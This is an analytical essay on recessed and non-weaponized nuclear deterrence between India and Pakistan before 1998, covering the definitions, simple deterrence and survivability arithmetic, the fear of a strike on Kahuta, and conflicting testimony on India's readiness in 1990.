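# Recessed and non-weaponized deterrence between India and Pakistan before 1998

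## The rivalry, the two programmes and the terms

From the 1980s until May 1998, India and Pakistan were both able to build nuclear weapons, and both denied having any. Strategists most often call this condition non-weaponized deterrence or recessed deterrence. Both terms rest on the claim that a rival who knows a bomb could be ready within hours, days or weeks will hold back from war much as if the bomb already existed. Two crises are relevant to this claim. One grew out of an Indian military exercise named Brasstacks in the winter of 1986–87, and the other out of an uprising in Kashmir in 1990. Neither became a war, and strategists still disagree about whether the unassembled weapons were part of the reason.

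### Kashmir and three wars

India and Pakistan have been at odds since August 1947, when Britain divided its Indian empire into India, a secular state with a Hindu majority, and Pakistan, a homeland for the subcontinent's Muslims whose two wings were separated by about a thousand miles of Indian territory. Jammu and Kashmir, a northern state with a Muslim majority, legally joined India, but Pakistan claimed it, and within months the two countries were at war. The fighting of 1947–48 divided the state, and India still holds roughly two-thirds of it, according to the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2021) in *India-Pakistan Nuclear Dynamics*. Another war in 1965 did not settle the dispute.

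In 1971 Pakistan's eastern wing declared independence, the Pakistani army tried to crush the revolt with great brutality, India intervened, and the wing became Bangladesh. Neil Joeck, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, described the opposite lessons that the two governments drew in *Nuclear Weapons Issues in South Asia* (1993). Many Pakistanis blamed India for the loss and expected it to attack what remained of the country. Their alliances had not helped them, since Washington had intended its pacts with Pakistan for use against communism and never against India. Pakistan's leaders concluded that only nuclear weapons could guarantee the country's survival. India's leaders concluded that their conventional forces were enough to deal with Pakistan, and that the treaty they had signed with the Soviet Union in August 1971 had kept China out of the war.

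Sood also reports a belief among Pakistani officers that India never accepted partition. Joeck, an American, reported much the same almost thirty years earlier, so the fact that Sood is Indian is not a reason to treat his account with caution.

Geography made the imbalance in conventional forces worse for Pakistan. Khushbakht Shahid of Pakistan's National Defence University points out in *Critical Appraisal of Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (2023) that some of the country's important cities and lines of communication lie close to the Indian border. Its army therefore has little ground to give up while it waits for help. Joeck noted that India and Pakistan also lacked the buffer that the United States and the Soviet Union had in the Cold War, when the two superpowers could at least hope to confine a war to their allies' territory.

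### Two programmes

India's nuclear programme was directed first at China, which defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964. Indian politicians argued for years over whether India should do the same. In May 1974 India set off a single plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Joeck reads the test as a warning to China that India could build weapons if it had to, but India did not go on to weaponize or deploy anything.

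The test was technically modest. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, puts its yield at perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, against about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Yields below about 6 kilotons have tended to raise doubts about whether a design works, and India's nuclear scientists came to regard a further test as technically necessary before the armed forces could take weapons into service. That test came twenty-four years after the first. Ashley Tellis (2001), in *India's Emerging Nuclear Posture*, sums up the policy of those years as "maintaining the option", meaning that India neither created an arsenal nor gave up its right to one.

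Pakistan set up an atomic energy commission in 1956, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to match an Indian bomb. But Ayub Khan, the country's military ruler, thought a bomb would be ruinously expensive and would strain the alliances with the West. The defeat of 1971 disgraced the army and brought Bhutto to power, and in January 1972 he gathered the country's scientists and urged them to develop nuclear weapons. This was more than two years before the Indian test, so the test may have sped up Pakistan's effort but cannot have been the original motive.

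From the mid-1970s a team under the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan built a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, to enrich uranium in centrifuges. Pakistan's first weapons used highly enriched uranium, and Zia Mian (2022), in *Pakistan*, describes them as simple fission designs. By the late 1980s President Zia ul-Haq could claim the capability in public. India continued to say that its own programme was peaceful.

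No treaty barred either country from building nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, only a country that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. India's test came seven years after that date, so India could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons. It refused, arguing that the treaty discriminates between countries that have the bomb and those that don't. Pakistan offered to sign if India signed at the same time, but Joeck notes that many Indians thought the offer was a bluff.

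| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1947–48 | India and Pakistan fight their first war over Kashmir |
| 1962 | China defeats India in a border war |
| 1964 | China tests its first nuclear weapon |
| 1965 | India and Pakistan fight a second war |
| December 1971 | Pakistan loses its eastern wing, which becomes Bangladesh |
| January 1972 | Bhutto urges Pakistan's scientists to build a bomb |
| May 1974 | India explodes its "peaceful" device |
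| 1986–87 | Brasstacks crisis |
| 1988 | India and Pakistan agree not to attack each other's nuclear facilities |
| 1990 | Kashmir crisis; the United States halts aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme |
| May 1998 | India tests nuclear weapons, and Pakistan follows the same month |

### From fissile material to a deliverable weapon

Turning a store of plutonium into a bomb mounted under an aircraft takes several stages of work, and a government can stop after any of them.

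1. Fissile material. The state enriches uranium, or separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, until it has enough for a bomb.
2. Components. Machinists shape the material into a core. Other engineers build what this account calls the trigger: the conventional explosives, detonators and electronics that squeeze the core and set off the chain reaction. They can fire the trigger around a dummy core and learn a good deal without a nuclear explosion.
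3. Device. Technicians put the core and the trigger together. The object can now explode, though it may be too big or too delicate to go anywhere.
4. Deliverable weapon. Engineers make the device small and sturdy enough for an aircraft or missile and add fuzes and safety locks. The air force modifies its aircraft, trains crews and writes procedures for arming and release.
5. Deployment. Crews join the weapons to their carriers and wait for orders.

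Weaponization runs from the second stage to the end of the fourth, but the stages can happen out of order. Pilots can practise with dummy bombs before anyone has machined a core, and missiles can be flown for years with conventional warheads. A country may therefore finish most of the fourth stage while the third remains undone. Such a country owns no complete weapon, but its assembly time, the time from the order to assemble until a weapon is ready for use, may be very short.

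A nuclear test is not on the list because some designs do not need one. The Hiroshima bomb simply fired one piece of uranium into another, and the United States used it without first testing the design. American scientists did test the plutonium bomb, in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima, and Hymans doubts that they would have trusted it otherwise. A test can also come well before a usable force. Hymans estimates that even after its tests of May 1998, India needed at least another year of work before it could credibly claim what Tellis calls a "force-in-being", a deterrent that a country can make ready in an emergency.

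Analysts have long treated a country's first test as the point at which it begins to "have the bomb". Hymans describes a drift since the 1990s towards a much earlier point, the possession of enough fissile material for a single weapon. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already argued that a country only weeks, days or hours away from being able to use a nuclear explosive has nuclear weapons for practical purposes. Hymans disagrees, citing North Korea. American intelligence credited it with one or two weapons from the early 1990s because of its plutonium, yet its first test, in 2006, probably yielded less than one kiloton. One failed test proves little about engineers in other countries, but it does show that the work between the first stage and the third can go wrong without anyone outside noticing, and perhaps without the builders noticing either.

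### What the terms mean

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. It depends on the attacker's judgement, so a state could in principle deter an attack at any stage of building a nuclear weapon, though no stage guarantees it.

A state has a latent capability when it has the materials, knowledge and facilities to produce a weapon but has not completed one. This capability belongs to the first two stages and implies no particular intention. Some analysts consider Japan, which honours the NPT and can produce plenty of plutonium, to have a latent capability.

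Opacity is a policy of denying, or not admitting, a nuclear capability that others believe exists. Because it concerns what a government says, a state can practise it at any stage of its nuclear programme. In his chapter of *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, edited by Johnson and Lewis (1995), Robert Joseph listed Israel among the undeclared nuclear states and credited it with a large and sophisticated stockpile. India and Pakistan were also opaque, but had far less nuclear capability.

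Existential deterrence is the claim that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation deters, whatever the size or doctrine of the force. Sood recounts the argument between two American strategists from which the idea descends. Bernard Brodie thought the risk of retaliation was sufficient, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon. Wohlstetter thought retaliation had to be certain, which required large forces able to survive a first strike. *INS Arihant and Credible Nuclear Deterrence* (2009), a brief from the New Delhi institute CAPS, cites North Korea as a state for which the suggestion of a bomb is enough, and adds that few others have been content with so little beyond the first years. India was content with it for longer than most. In *India's Nuclear Deterrent* (2014), Arun Prakash, a former head of the Indian navy, complains that this preference kept the military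 out of nuclear decisions and made the deterrent less credible. Like opacity, existential deterrence has no stage of its own. It is a theory about how little a state needs, and in its strongest form, it holds that the second stage is enough.

Non-weaponized deterrence relies on a state's known ability to build a weapon quickly. The state keeps no complete weapon, so it stops short of the third stage, but it may prepare aircraft and crews as far as it likes. The rival must know about the capability to be deterred by it.

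The term "recessed deterrence" comes from Jasjit Singh, an Indian air commodore turned strategist. Debalina Ghoshal's *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture* (2016) quotes the definition he published in 1998, which describes "a credible nuclear weapons capability" that a country can draw on for political and diplomatic purposes, and from which it can "deploy a nuclear arsenal within a defined time-frame" and use it effectively in war. Elsewhere he described the capability as politically available at any time but militarily "recessed".

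The definition specifies a purpose and an interval, but not whether the warheads are finished. Singh was stricter about the means of delivery. In 1996 he told Reuters that recessed deterrence needed an operationally tested missile, which would take two or three dozen test flights. A state with recessed deterrence, as he described it, has therefore done much of the fourth stage and held back from the fifth. He did not specify whether it has also completed the third.

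Ghoshal closes that gap by clearly distinguishing the two terms. In recessed deterrence, she writes, a state develops warheads but does not mate them with aircraft or missiles; in non-weaponized deterrence, it gathers the fissile material and technology but never completes a warhead. Shahid repeats the distinction, which is helpful but postdates the events. Ghoshal drew it eighteen years after the 1998 tests, and the commentary she cites in support dates from October 1997, seven years after the Kashmir crisis.

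Writers in the 1990s used looser language. In 1995, Joseph placed India and Pakistan among states able to assemble weapons "in short order", but wrote in the same sentence that both probably possessed "relatively crude weapons". It is unclear whether he thought the weapons existed. Later authors have not agreed on the terms either. Shahid reports that in Tellis's version of recessed deterrence, India would produce no new weapons but would go on making fissile material and developing missiles, which is close to what Ghoshal calls non-weaponized. When a participant in the crises, or an analyst writing soon after them, uses either term, the word alone does not establish what weapons or components a country had.

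### What the two states did and what Perkovich proposed

"Non-weaponized deterrence" has been used to mean two different things. One is the situation that existed, in which India and Pakistan each held back, for its own reasons, from declaring or deploying nuclear weapons. Neither had promised the other to keep its weapons unassembled, and no inspectors verified that they were. Their only nuclear agreement, from 1988, prohibited attacks on each other's nuclear facilities and required them to exchange lists of the facilities' locations, but it did not limit activities at those facilities.

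The other is a proposal. George Perkovich, who ran a security programme at an American foundation, argued in the same 1995 collection that the two countries should declare a policy of not assembling or deploying nuclear weapons and accept verification of it. He used the phrase both for the existing situation, which he called "the current nonweaponized deterrent", and for the regime he wanted to build, because he was presenting the regime as a small step from where the two countries already stood. But in the crises of 1986–87 and 1990 neither side had the assurance that his inspections and declarations were meant to provide. Those crises therefore did not test his proposal, whether latent weapons kept the peace or made matters more dangerous.

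### A core in one building, a trigger in another

Suppose a state keeps a machined core in one building and, in another, a trigger that its engineers have fired successfully around a dummy core. Which of the terms applies?

A country that keeps the parts of a bomb, including a finished core, in two buildings has a very advanced latent capability but no device, because nobody has put the parts together. If it relies on those parts to deter a rival who knows about them, it is practising non-weaponized deterrence. Perkovich would have agreed, with some reluctance. He wrote that ideally neither India nor Pakistan would keep finished cores, but he noted that each was believed to have a small number already, and he thought cores were too small for any inspection to establish that there were none.

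Ghoshal's distinction should lead to the same answer, because there is no finished warhead. But her definition of recessed deterrence includes weapons that are "completely unassembled" in peacetime. A core and a trigger in separate buildings could well be called an unassembled weapon, so the example could fall on both sides of her distinction.

Pakistan is a real example. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin 2009), a report for the US Congress, said that Pakistan reportedly stored its fissile cores apart from the explosives, and both apart from the aircraft and missiles, but still counted about 60 warheads. By then Pakistan had tested and declared itself a nuclear power, and nobody hesitated to call the separated parts weapons. Wohlstetter would have called them weapons even before the tests. Under the NPT's definition, having these parts did not make Pakistan a nuclear-weapon state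 before the tests and does not make it one now.

Singh's definition is more useful here than the later line because it puts less weight on how close together the buildings are. A state has a recessed deterrent if its air force has modified its aircraft and rehearsed the whole sequence, and its government can count on having an arsenal within, say, three days of the order. If no aircraft can carry the finished device, the state has the components for an explosion but nothing to deploy, even if the buildings are close together. An Indian or Pakistani planner in 1990 who had learned of such a core and trigger would still have needed to know how long assembly would take and whether anything could carry the device.

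## How an unassembled weapon could deter, and how it could invite attack

A government thinking of attacking a country with an unassembled bomb has to guess whether the bomb would be ready in time and whether the country's leaders would use it. A simple inequality puts these guesses together. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the probability that the victim can complete and deliver a weapon in time. Let r be its estimate of the probability that the victim would then use the weapon, and D the damage it would do. Let G be the attacker's net gain from the war if nobody uses a nuclear weapon. Deterrence holds when

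q × r × D > G

### What the attacker has to believe

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic behind existential deterrence. Suppose the attacker expects to gain 10 units from an invasion and would lose 1,000 units if a bomb destroyed one of its cities. Only the ratio between these numbers matters. If the attacker puts q and r at 0.5 each, its expected loss is 250, far more than the gain. With r still at 0.5, q would have to fall to 0.02 for the invasion to break even.

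| Case | What the victim really has | q | r | Expected loss | Gain | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, known capability | Parts ready to assemble | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 | 10 | Yes |
| Invasion, successful bluff | Nothing usable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Invasion, well-kept secret | Parts ready to assemble | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Border raid, known capability | Parts ready to assemble | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 | No |

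The calculation depends only on what the attacker believes the victim has, so a bluff can satisfy the condition for as long as the attacker half believes it, but a real capability that the attacker has never heard of cannot. In *An Impossible Game*, the political scientist Mario Carranza (1999) likewise writes that a deterrent threat needs a capability, a clearly communicated willingness to use it, and an adversary who perceives both. A government that denies having the capability can hardly announce when it would use it. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Scott Sagan describes the tests of May 1998 as a loud announcement by both countries, especially to each other, that they could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

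The border raid fails the test for a different reason. Leaders who would use a bomb to save their country from dismemberment would probably not use one over a lost mountain post, so r is tiny and the raid goes ahead. The same unassembled weapon can therefore deter an invasion but not smaller attacks. Delay may also lower r. Ghoshal argues that separating warheads helps by giving leaders more time to act rationally in a crisis, but a leader with three days to reflect may decide against retaliating, and the attacker may expect this. Carranza puts the weak credibility of its threats first among the problems of a recessed deterrent.

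Mistaken beliefs can also make an attack more likely. In one of Carranza's scenarios for the period after the tests, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to halt an Indian advance because it wrongly believes that India has none ready. India does have bombs in this scenario, but Pakistan's estimate of q is close to zero.

The estimate of q combines the chances that the components survive, that technicians assemble them in time, and that the aircraft get through. If each has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, q is about 0.51. Skills also fade. A Hudson Institute study of whether the United States could rely on rebuilding weapons after disarmament lists the loss of knowledge, the upkeep of delivery systems and the gradual decay of the whole programme among the difficulties. The problem was less acute for India and Pakistan because they had active programmes, but a deterrent kept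 in parts still needs people who practise assembling it.

According to Carranza, McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, coined the phrase "existential deterrence." He used it to describe deterrence between two superpowers that each had so many thermonuclear weapons that they could retaliate after the strongest possible first strike. Proliferation optimists, Carranza's term for those who think the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely, later applied the phrase to small, unassembled arsenals. That is quite a stretch, because Bundy could take q for granted, while q is the main thing in doubt for a country with a few cores in storage. An attacker might destroy the parts before anyone assembles them.

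### Needles in haystacks

General Krishnaswami Sundarji, who had commanded the Indian army during Brasstacks, thought that concealment would protect an unassembled arsenal from a disarming attack. Writing in 1995, alongside Perkovich, he argued that if India kept its deterrent "unweaponized" and "undeployed", an enemy would have to find "parts of many needles in many haystacks". India could assemble those parts within hours to days at other hidden sites. He borrowed part of the argument from Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist best known for holding that more nuclear states may mean fewer wars. Waltz had pointed out that to disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker must know that the warheads are few, exactly how many there are and where, and that nobody will move or fire them before its own weapons arrive. It must also be sure that it has all of this right.

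Sundarji was writing about China, which he thought might try nuclear blackmail if India could not deter it. He admitted that Indian planners might be less confident than they would like that some of their weapons would survive an attack, but he thought China would be deterred because its planners could not be certain of destroying them all. He also thought survival "highly probable" if India put its weapons on railway wagons and added dummies, so he did not regard separation as the only way to hide an arsenal, or necessarily the best.

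Storing a weapon's parts at separate sites can make a usable weapon less likely to survive an attack. Suppose a country has two complete weapons at two sites, and an attacker has an independent 0.7 chance of finding and destroying each site. The chance of losing both weapons is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that at least one survives is 0.51. If the country instead keeps two cores and two triggers at four sites, each with the same chance of being destroyed, at least one core survives with probability 0.51, and so does at least one trigger. A weapon needs both, so the chance that the country still has the parts for one is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26.

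Splitting the weapons has halved the chance of retaliation, even though the attacker now has four targets instead of two, because destroying both cores or both triggers is enough to disarm the country. To restore the chance of retaliation to 0.51, dispersal would have to cut each site's risk of destruction from 0.7 to about 0.53.

| Weapons | Chance that at least one whole weapon survives | Chance that a usable pair survives, if split | Risk per site at which splitting breaks even |
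|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The loss from splitting weapons into components shrinks as the number of weapons grows, so the word "many" is important in Sundarji's image. The loss is severe with two weapons but slight with ten, when a modest improvement in concealment makes up for it.

Storing cores and triggers separately may well bring that improvement. A core's small size, which worried Perkovich when he considered inspections, would also make it hard to target in a bombing raid. A trigger without nuclear material could be kept in an ordinary ammunition store. However, the calculation assumes that any core fits any trigger and that the attacker's chance of success at one site doesn't depend on what happens at the others. The second assumption would fail if an informer gave the attacker a list of the sites, and four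 hiding places would then be no safer than two.

Ghoshal argues that separating warheads from aircraft or missiles improves survival because the attacker has to choose which to destroy. But destroying either would be enough, since a country needs both to retaliate. Carranza points out that Pakistan had only a limited number of airfields that could take nuclear strike aircraft, and argues that hiding the bombs would achieve nothing if India disabled those airfields. India had more territory to disperse in and was less exposed, so Sundarji's haystack argument, which was about India, applies only partly to Pakistan.

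The arithmetic counts against the idea that a dismantled arsenal is safer than a complete one of the same size, but it does not come close to refuting Sundarji's weaker claim that an attacker could not be certain of success. If we put 0.26 into the deterrence condition and assume a 0.9 probability that a country whose nuclear stores had just been bombed would use whatever it had left, the attacker's expected loss is 0.26 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 234, against a gain of 10. No government would take that risk for an ordinary gain.

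### The race to assemble

Deterrence becomes harder in a crisis, when an attacker may strike partly to avoid a nuclear attack on itself.

Suppose India and Pakistan are close to war, and one of them orders its technicians to assemble its two weapons as a precaution. Guards and vehicles gather at the stores, and crews prepare particular aircraft. The other side sees some or all of this and cannot tell whether it is a precaution or a decision to strike. If it thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its rival will use the weapons once they are complete, the expected loss is 400 from waiting and 234 from bombing the four sites at once. Attacking now has the lower expected loss, though it would have been absurd in peacetime, when the chance of nuclear use was perhaps one in a hundred.

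Had the rival kept two complete weapons from the start, the same strike would have had an expected loss of 459, and waiting would have been better. On these numbers, keeping the parts separate preserves deterrence in peacetime but weakens it in the crisis. Assembly makes the weapons more vulnerable for a while, because a core and a trigger have to travel to the same place, and the movement may reveal it. If the parts come together at two sites, and the attacker's chance of destroying each rises to 0.9, the probability that a weapon survives drops to 0.19. That probability recovers only once the crews have finished assembly and moved the weapons elsewhere.

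This danger arises only if the rival can see assembly under way and assembly takes longer than the strike that would interrupt it. Sundarji spoke of hours to days for assembly, while Carranza gives the longest flight time of a ballistic missile between the two countries as five to seven minutes. Aircraft take longer and a raid needs planning, but a government that had prepared one in advance could still expect to strike before assembly was finished. Such an attack had a precedent in the 1971 war, when each air force tried to destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. Carranza counts the Indian attempt a success and the Pakistani one a failure, although both sides had tried to protect their planes.

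Hiding the assembly would remove the signal, but it would also leave a rival unable to confirm that assembly had not begun. In a crisis, the rival might assume that it had. If both countries have unassembled weapons, each has a reason to start assembling them as soon as it suspects the other has. The side that finishes first will have complete weapons for some hours while its rival has none, and it may not expect to be in so strong a position again. Leaders who foresee this might secretly assemble a few weapons long before any crisis, which would avoid the race but abandon non-weaponized deterrence.

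Perkovich, who favoured leaving weapons unassembled, recognised part of the problem. He thought that a proven ballistic missile in either country's hands could threaten the other's nuclear capability "in a bolt-from-the-blue scenario", whether or not the weapons were assembled, and that the lost time would undermine the threatened country's confidence in a deterrent it still had to assemble. He therefore treated missiles as the greatest threat to this arrangement. He proposed adding time between every stage from crisis to launch. That would help if both countries did it together, but a country that lengthened only its own assembly time would fall further behind its rival in assembling its weapons.

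### Does delay cool a crisis?

Jasjit Singh, quoted by Ghoshal, claimed that recessed deterrence provides "a fire-break in escalation of tensions beyond a certain level", because the adversary would have to work out how India might respond. Ghoshal adds that keeping warheads and delivery systems apart gives governments time to step back. Her example is the 1999 fighting at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir, when neither arsenal was ready to launch and, she says, there was enough time to de-escalate. Both countries had already tested nuclear weapons by then, and the fact that the war ended without nuclear use does not by itself show whether the delay made the difference.

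Carranza's assessment is more telling because he is critical of nuclear deterrence and wants both countries to disarm. He accepts that non-weaponized deterrence gave India and Pakistan "ample time" to settle a crisis before it reached the nuclear level, and that it let them postpone the problem of controlling ready weapons.

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls that problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise. An unassembled weapon meets the "never" requirement about as well as any weapon can, because no officer can fire it on his own while its core and trigger are in separate buildings, but it meets the "always" requirement poorly. Leaders may accept this in peacetime. "When war is unlikely, existential deterrence is cheap", Feaver writes in a passage that Carranza quotes, but he expects leaders to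 change their minds as war becomes more likely and the pressure to make retaliation certain grows. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) likewise describes states whose control arrangements may change during a crisis, with consequences for deliberate, inadvertent and unauthorized use.

If Feaver is right, the delay created by keeping weapons unassembled is least reliable in a crisis, when leaders have the strongest reason to end it. Indian or Pakistani leaders would then hand complete weapons to crews with little experience of them. They might also let local commanders decide whether to use the weapons, for fear that a strike by the other side would kill the leadership before it could give the order.

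Sagan's objections concern the armed forces more than the leaders. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, summarises his argument that military organizations are only "boundedly rational" and that their habits can produce deterrence failures no sensible government would choose. Officers tend to favour preventive war, particularly when a rival has started to build a bomb and there is still time to destroy its facilities. Sagan sees the greatest danger where civilians do not firmly control the army. Carranza also reports Sagan's view that a military bureaucracy may neglect to protect a small arsenal because it would rather spend the money on something else.

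These objections were aimed at new nuclear states in general, and they don't all apply equally to an unassembled weapon. Unauthorized launch is much less of a worry, but preventive war is a greater one, because a programme that has not yet produced a complete weapon is the target such officers would have in mind. The neglect of protection could be a smaller or a larger problem. Two guarded buildings may cost less than a fleet of mobile launchers, but concealment requires years of discipline from people who may see little point in it.

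Optimists reply that the countries concerned need never assemble their weapons, and so need never choose between tight control and delegation. Jordan Seng, an optimist, adds that a small arsenal is easy to run from the centre and that a handful of telephone calls would be enough. Pessimists doubt that the telephones could be relied on. Carranza also objects that none of the five declared nuclear powers ever ran its arsenal as though existential deterrence were sufficient. That is true, but India had gone twenty-four years between tests without building a deployed force, so the record of the five does not necessarily hold for other states.

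*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002) argues that nuclear weapons stabilise and destabilise at the same time, so there is a trade-off whichever effect is stronger. Unassembled weapons fit this argument because they lower the risk of accidents and theft at all times but may raise the risk of a first strike during rare, brief crises. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often crises occur and how visible assembly is during them.

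### The fear of a strike on Kahuta

By the early 1980s preventive attack was a real possibility. Israel had used American-built F-16s to destroy an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was an obvious candidate for a similar attack. The Indian air force studied the feasibility of attacking the plant that year, according to the analyst W. P. S. Sidhu in the Brookings Institution's *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*.

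Documents in William Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) show that American officials took the possibility of an Indian strike seriously. In an August 1984 memorandum, the CIA's officer responsible for warnings told the agency's director that a strike was "a near-term possibility". He expected Pakistan to retaliate against Indian nuclear facilities and thought full-scale war would probably follow. He called the strike "preemptive", but in the terms used here it would have been preventive, because Pakistan had no weapon that it was about to use. The agency's best technical estimate, given in the same memorandum, was that Pakistan was at least two years from producing a significant amount of fissile material. According to Burr, Indian leaders were thought to believe that Pakistan already had enough for a bomb.

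That gap between belief and capability is the worst position for a country with a nuclear programme. Indian officials who thought Pakistan was close to having a bomb had a growing reason to attack, and Pakistan did not yet have one to retaliate with. In the inequality, G began to rise before q did.

In September 1984 President Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to keep uranium enrichment below five percent, a level suitable for reactor fuel but far too low for weapons. The talking points drafted for the ambassador who was to deliver the letter included a warning that India was likely "at some point" to take military action against the programme, and an offer of American help in deterring such an attack if Pakistan moved towards international safeguards. Burr found no record of whether the ambassador made the offer. If he did, the risk of an Indian attack had become a reason for Pakistan to limit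 the programme as well as a reason to finish it.

In a November 1984 assessment reported by Zee News, the CIA judged that an Indian air raid could stop Pakistan from producing nuclear weapons for several years, and that Pakistan's poor command and communications would prevent it from blunting a massed attack. India never carried out such a raid, and a book covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives one explanation. According to the book, Indian officers travelled secretly to Israel in February 1983 to buy equipment for neutralising Kahuta's air defences. That autumn in Vienna, Munir Ahmed Khan, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, warned his Indian colleague Raja Ramanna that if India hit Kahuta, Pakistan would attack Trombay, the nuclear research centre at Bombay. India then put its plans on hold.

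A newspaper's report of a book is weak evidence for a conversation between two men in Vienna, but the CIA's forecast of a counter-strike on Indian nuclear facilities makes the threat plausible. The threat would also have satisfied the deterrence condition without a nuclear weapon. Even if Pakistan could not stop the Indian bombers, it needed only to get a few of its own aircraft through to Trombay, where ordinary bombs might have spread radioactive material beside one of India's largest cities. The threat of such a strike could therefore have restrained India in these years without an unassembled bomb, and the CIA's estimate of Pakistan's progress makes the bomb an unlikely explanation.

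To address this danger, Zia and the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, endorsed in 1985 what became the non-attack agreement of 1988. Brasstacks, which some analysts suspect was meant to provoke a war in which India could destroy Pakistan's programme, took place between those dates. Waltz argues that an attacker needs to know where its targets are, and the lists of facilities exchanged under the agreement disclose some of them. Listing a large enrichment plant reveals little, because the rival already knows where it is. The owner of a core in an unmarked store would have more reason to rely on secrecy than on the agreement. The agreement entered into force only in January 1991, as Carranza notes, so it did not bind either government in the crises of 1986–87 and 1990.

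## What each country could have used, 1984 to 1998

India and Pakistan acquired fissile material, devices, suitable aircraft, trained crews and a chain of command in stages, and most of the evidence for the timing comes from what officials said years later. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani, who interviewed many of the Indians involved, explains in *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2014) that they avoided putting sensitive decisions on paper, and that some drew up plans in pencil and destroyed them after the meeting.

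Pakistan's programme is no better documented. Feroz Hassan Khan's *Eating Grass* draws on declassified American records and dozens of interviews with the scientists, generals and politicians who ran the programme, so it also depends heavily on insiders. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) warns that public sources often conflict. It leaves some contradictions in place to show how false information may have shaped the record.

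The most important dates for judging what either country could have done are January 1987, at the height of the Brasstacks crisis; May 1990, late in the Kashmir crisis; and early 1998, just before the tests.

### India before 1989

In January 1987 India had a stock of plutonium and a design it had tested once, in 1974, but no bomb that an aircraft could carry. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a study of Indian archives from 1973 to 1976, suggests that nobody developed a delivery system alongside the 1974 device. The finance ministry nevertheless wanted to count the explosion as a deterrent, but the defence ministry disagreed because India had no weaponization programme.

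India revived its weapons work in 1980 in response to Pakistan's efforts. It planned tests of more advanced designs for 1982–83 but cancelled them under American pressure, as Kampani (2011) recounts in *Threats, Institutions, and Nuclear Learning*. In the same years government scientists tried to fit a bomb under the Jaguar, a strike aircraft bought from Britain, but found that the bomb's container hung too close to the ground. They turned to the French Mirage 2000 instead. Work on it began in 1986, according to the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive.

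Rajiv Gandhi said in 1985 that India would need only "a few weeks or a few months" to become a nuclear power. Kampani contrasts this with the roughly six years India took once it started in earnest. Gandhi's figure is believable if he meant another test explosion, but that would not have given the air force a bomb it could drop. Rediff describes a West German intelligence report from the same year that included one agent's unconfirmed claim that India's nuclear scientists had orders to test within two months of any Pakistani test.

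The analyst Sanjay Badri-Maharaj believes India had a rudimentary delivery system by 1986–88. Nuclear Weapon Archive, which reports his claim, presumes he meant the experimental Mirage and adds that the system did not pass a full drop test until May 1994.

### Two dozen bombs, or none

Kampani's book *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy* reports that in the spring of 1988 Indian leaders received what they regarded as confirmation that China had given Pakistan a bomb design and that Pakistan had at least three devices of 15 to 20 kilotons each. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001), Gandhi ordered an arsenal a year later, on 18 March 1989, and Naresh Chandra, a senior defence official, secretly directed the work. People close to the programme contradict each other about what it had produced by May 1990, fourteen months after the order.

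*Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia* (Chari, Cheema and Cohen, 2003), a study of the 1990 crisis by an Indian, a Pakistani and an American scholar, collects much of this testimony. The largest claim it discusses comes from Perkovich's history of the Indian programme, which reports that India readied at least two dozen weapons between 1988 and 1990 for quick assembly and possible dispersal to airbases. Perkovich relied on K. Subrahmanyam, a former official and prominent strategist, and an unnamed person. Subrahmanyam also wrote that "the first Indian nuclear deterrent came into existence in early 1990", but this is not independent confirmation because he was one of Perkovich's sources.

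A senior official told the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa that India could have tightened the bolts on a bomb but was "far from ready" to deliver it. Chengappa still concluded that India could have pushed one out of a fighter, much as the Americans had done in the 1940s. Chari and colleagues reject the comparison because the Americans used a specially modified bomber and tested it exhaustively first.

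B. G. Deshmukh, the prime minister's principal secretary during the crisis, wrote in 1994 that Rajiv Gandhi had directed the defence establishment to plan on the basis that India had no nuclear weapons. If Pakistan used one, the armed forces were to dismember Pakistan by conventional means. Deshmukh would probably have known the facts, because in Kampani's account the only people in the nuclear chain of command in 1990 were the prime minister, his principal secretary and the defence minister's scientific adviser. But the instruction does not prove that India had no nuclear weapons. Officials were hiding the programme from most of the armed forces, and they could have told the generals to plan without nuclear weapons even if some were in storage.

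Chari and colleagues also interviewed people who held sensitive posts during the crisis. The interviewees said that India had no deliverable nuclear weapon at the time, and they believed that Pakistan had none either.

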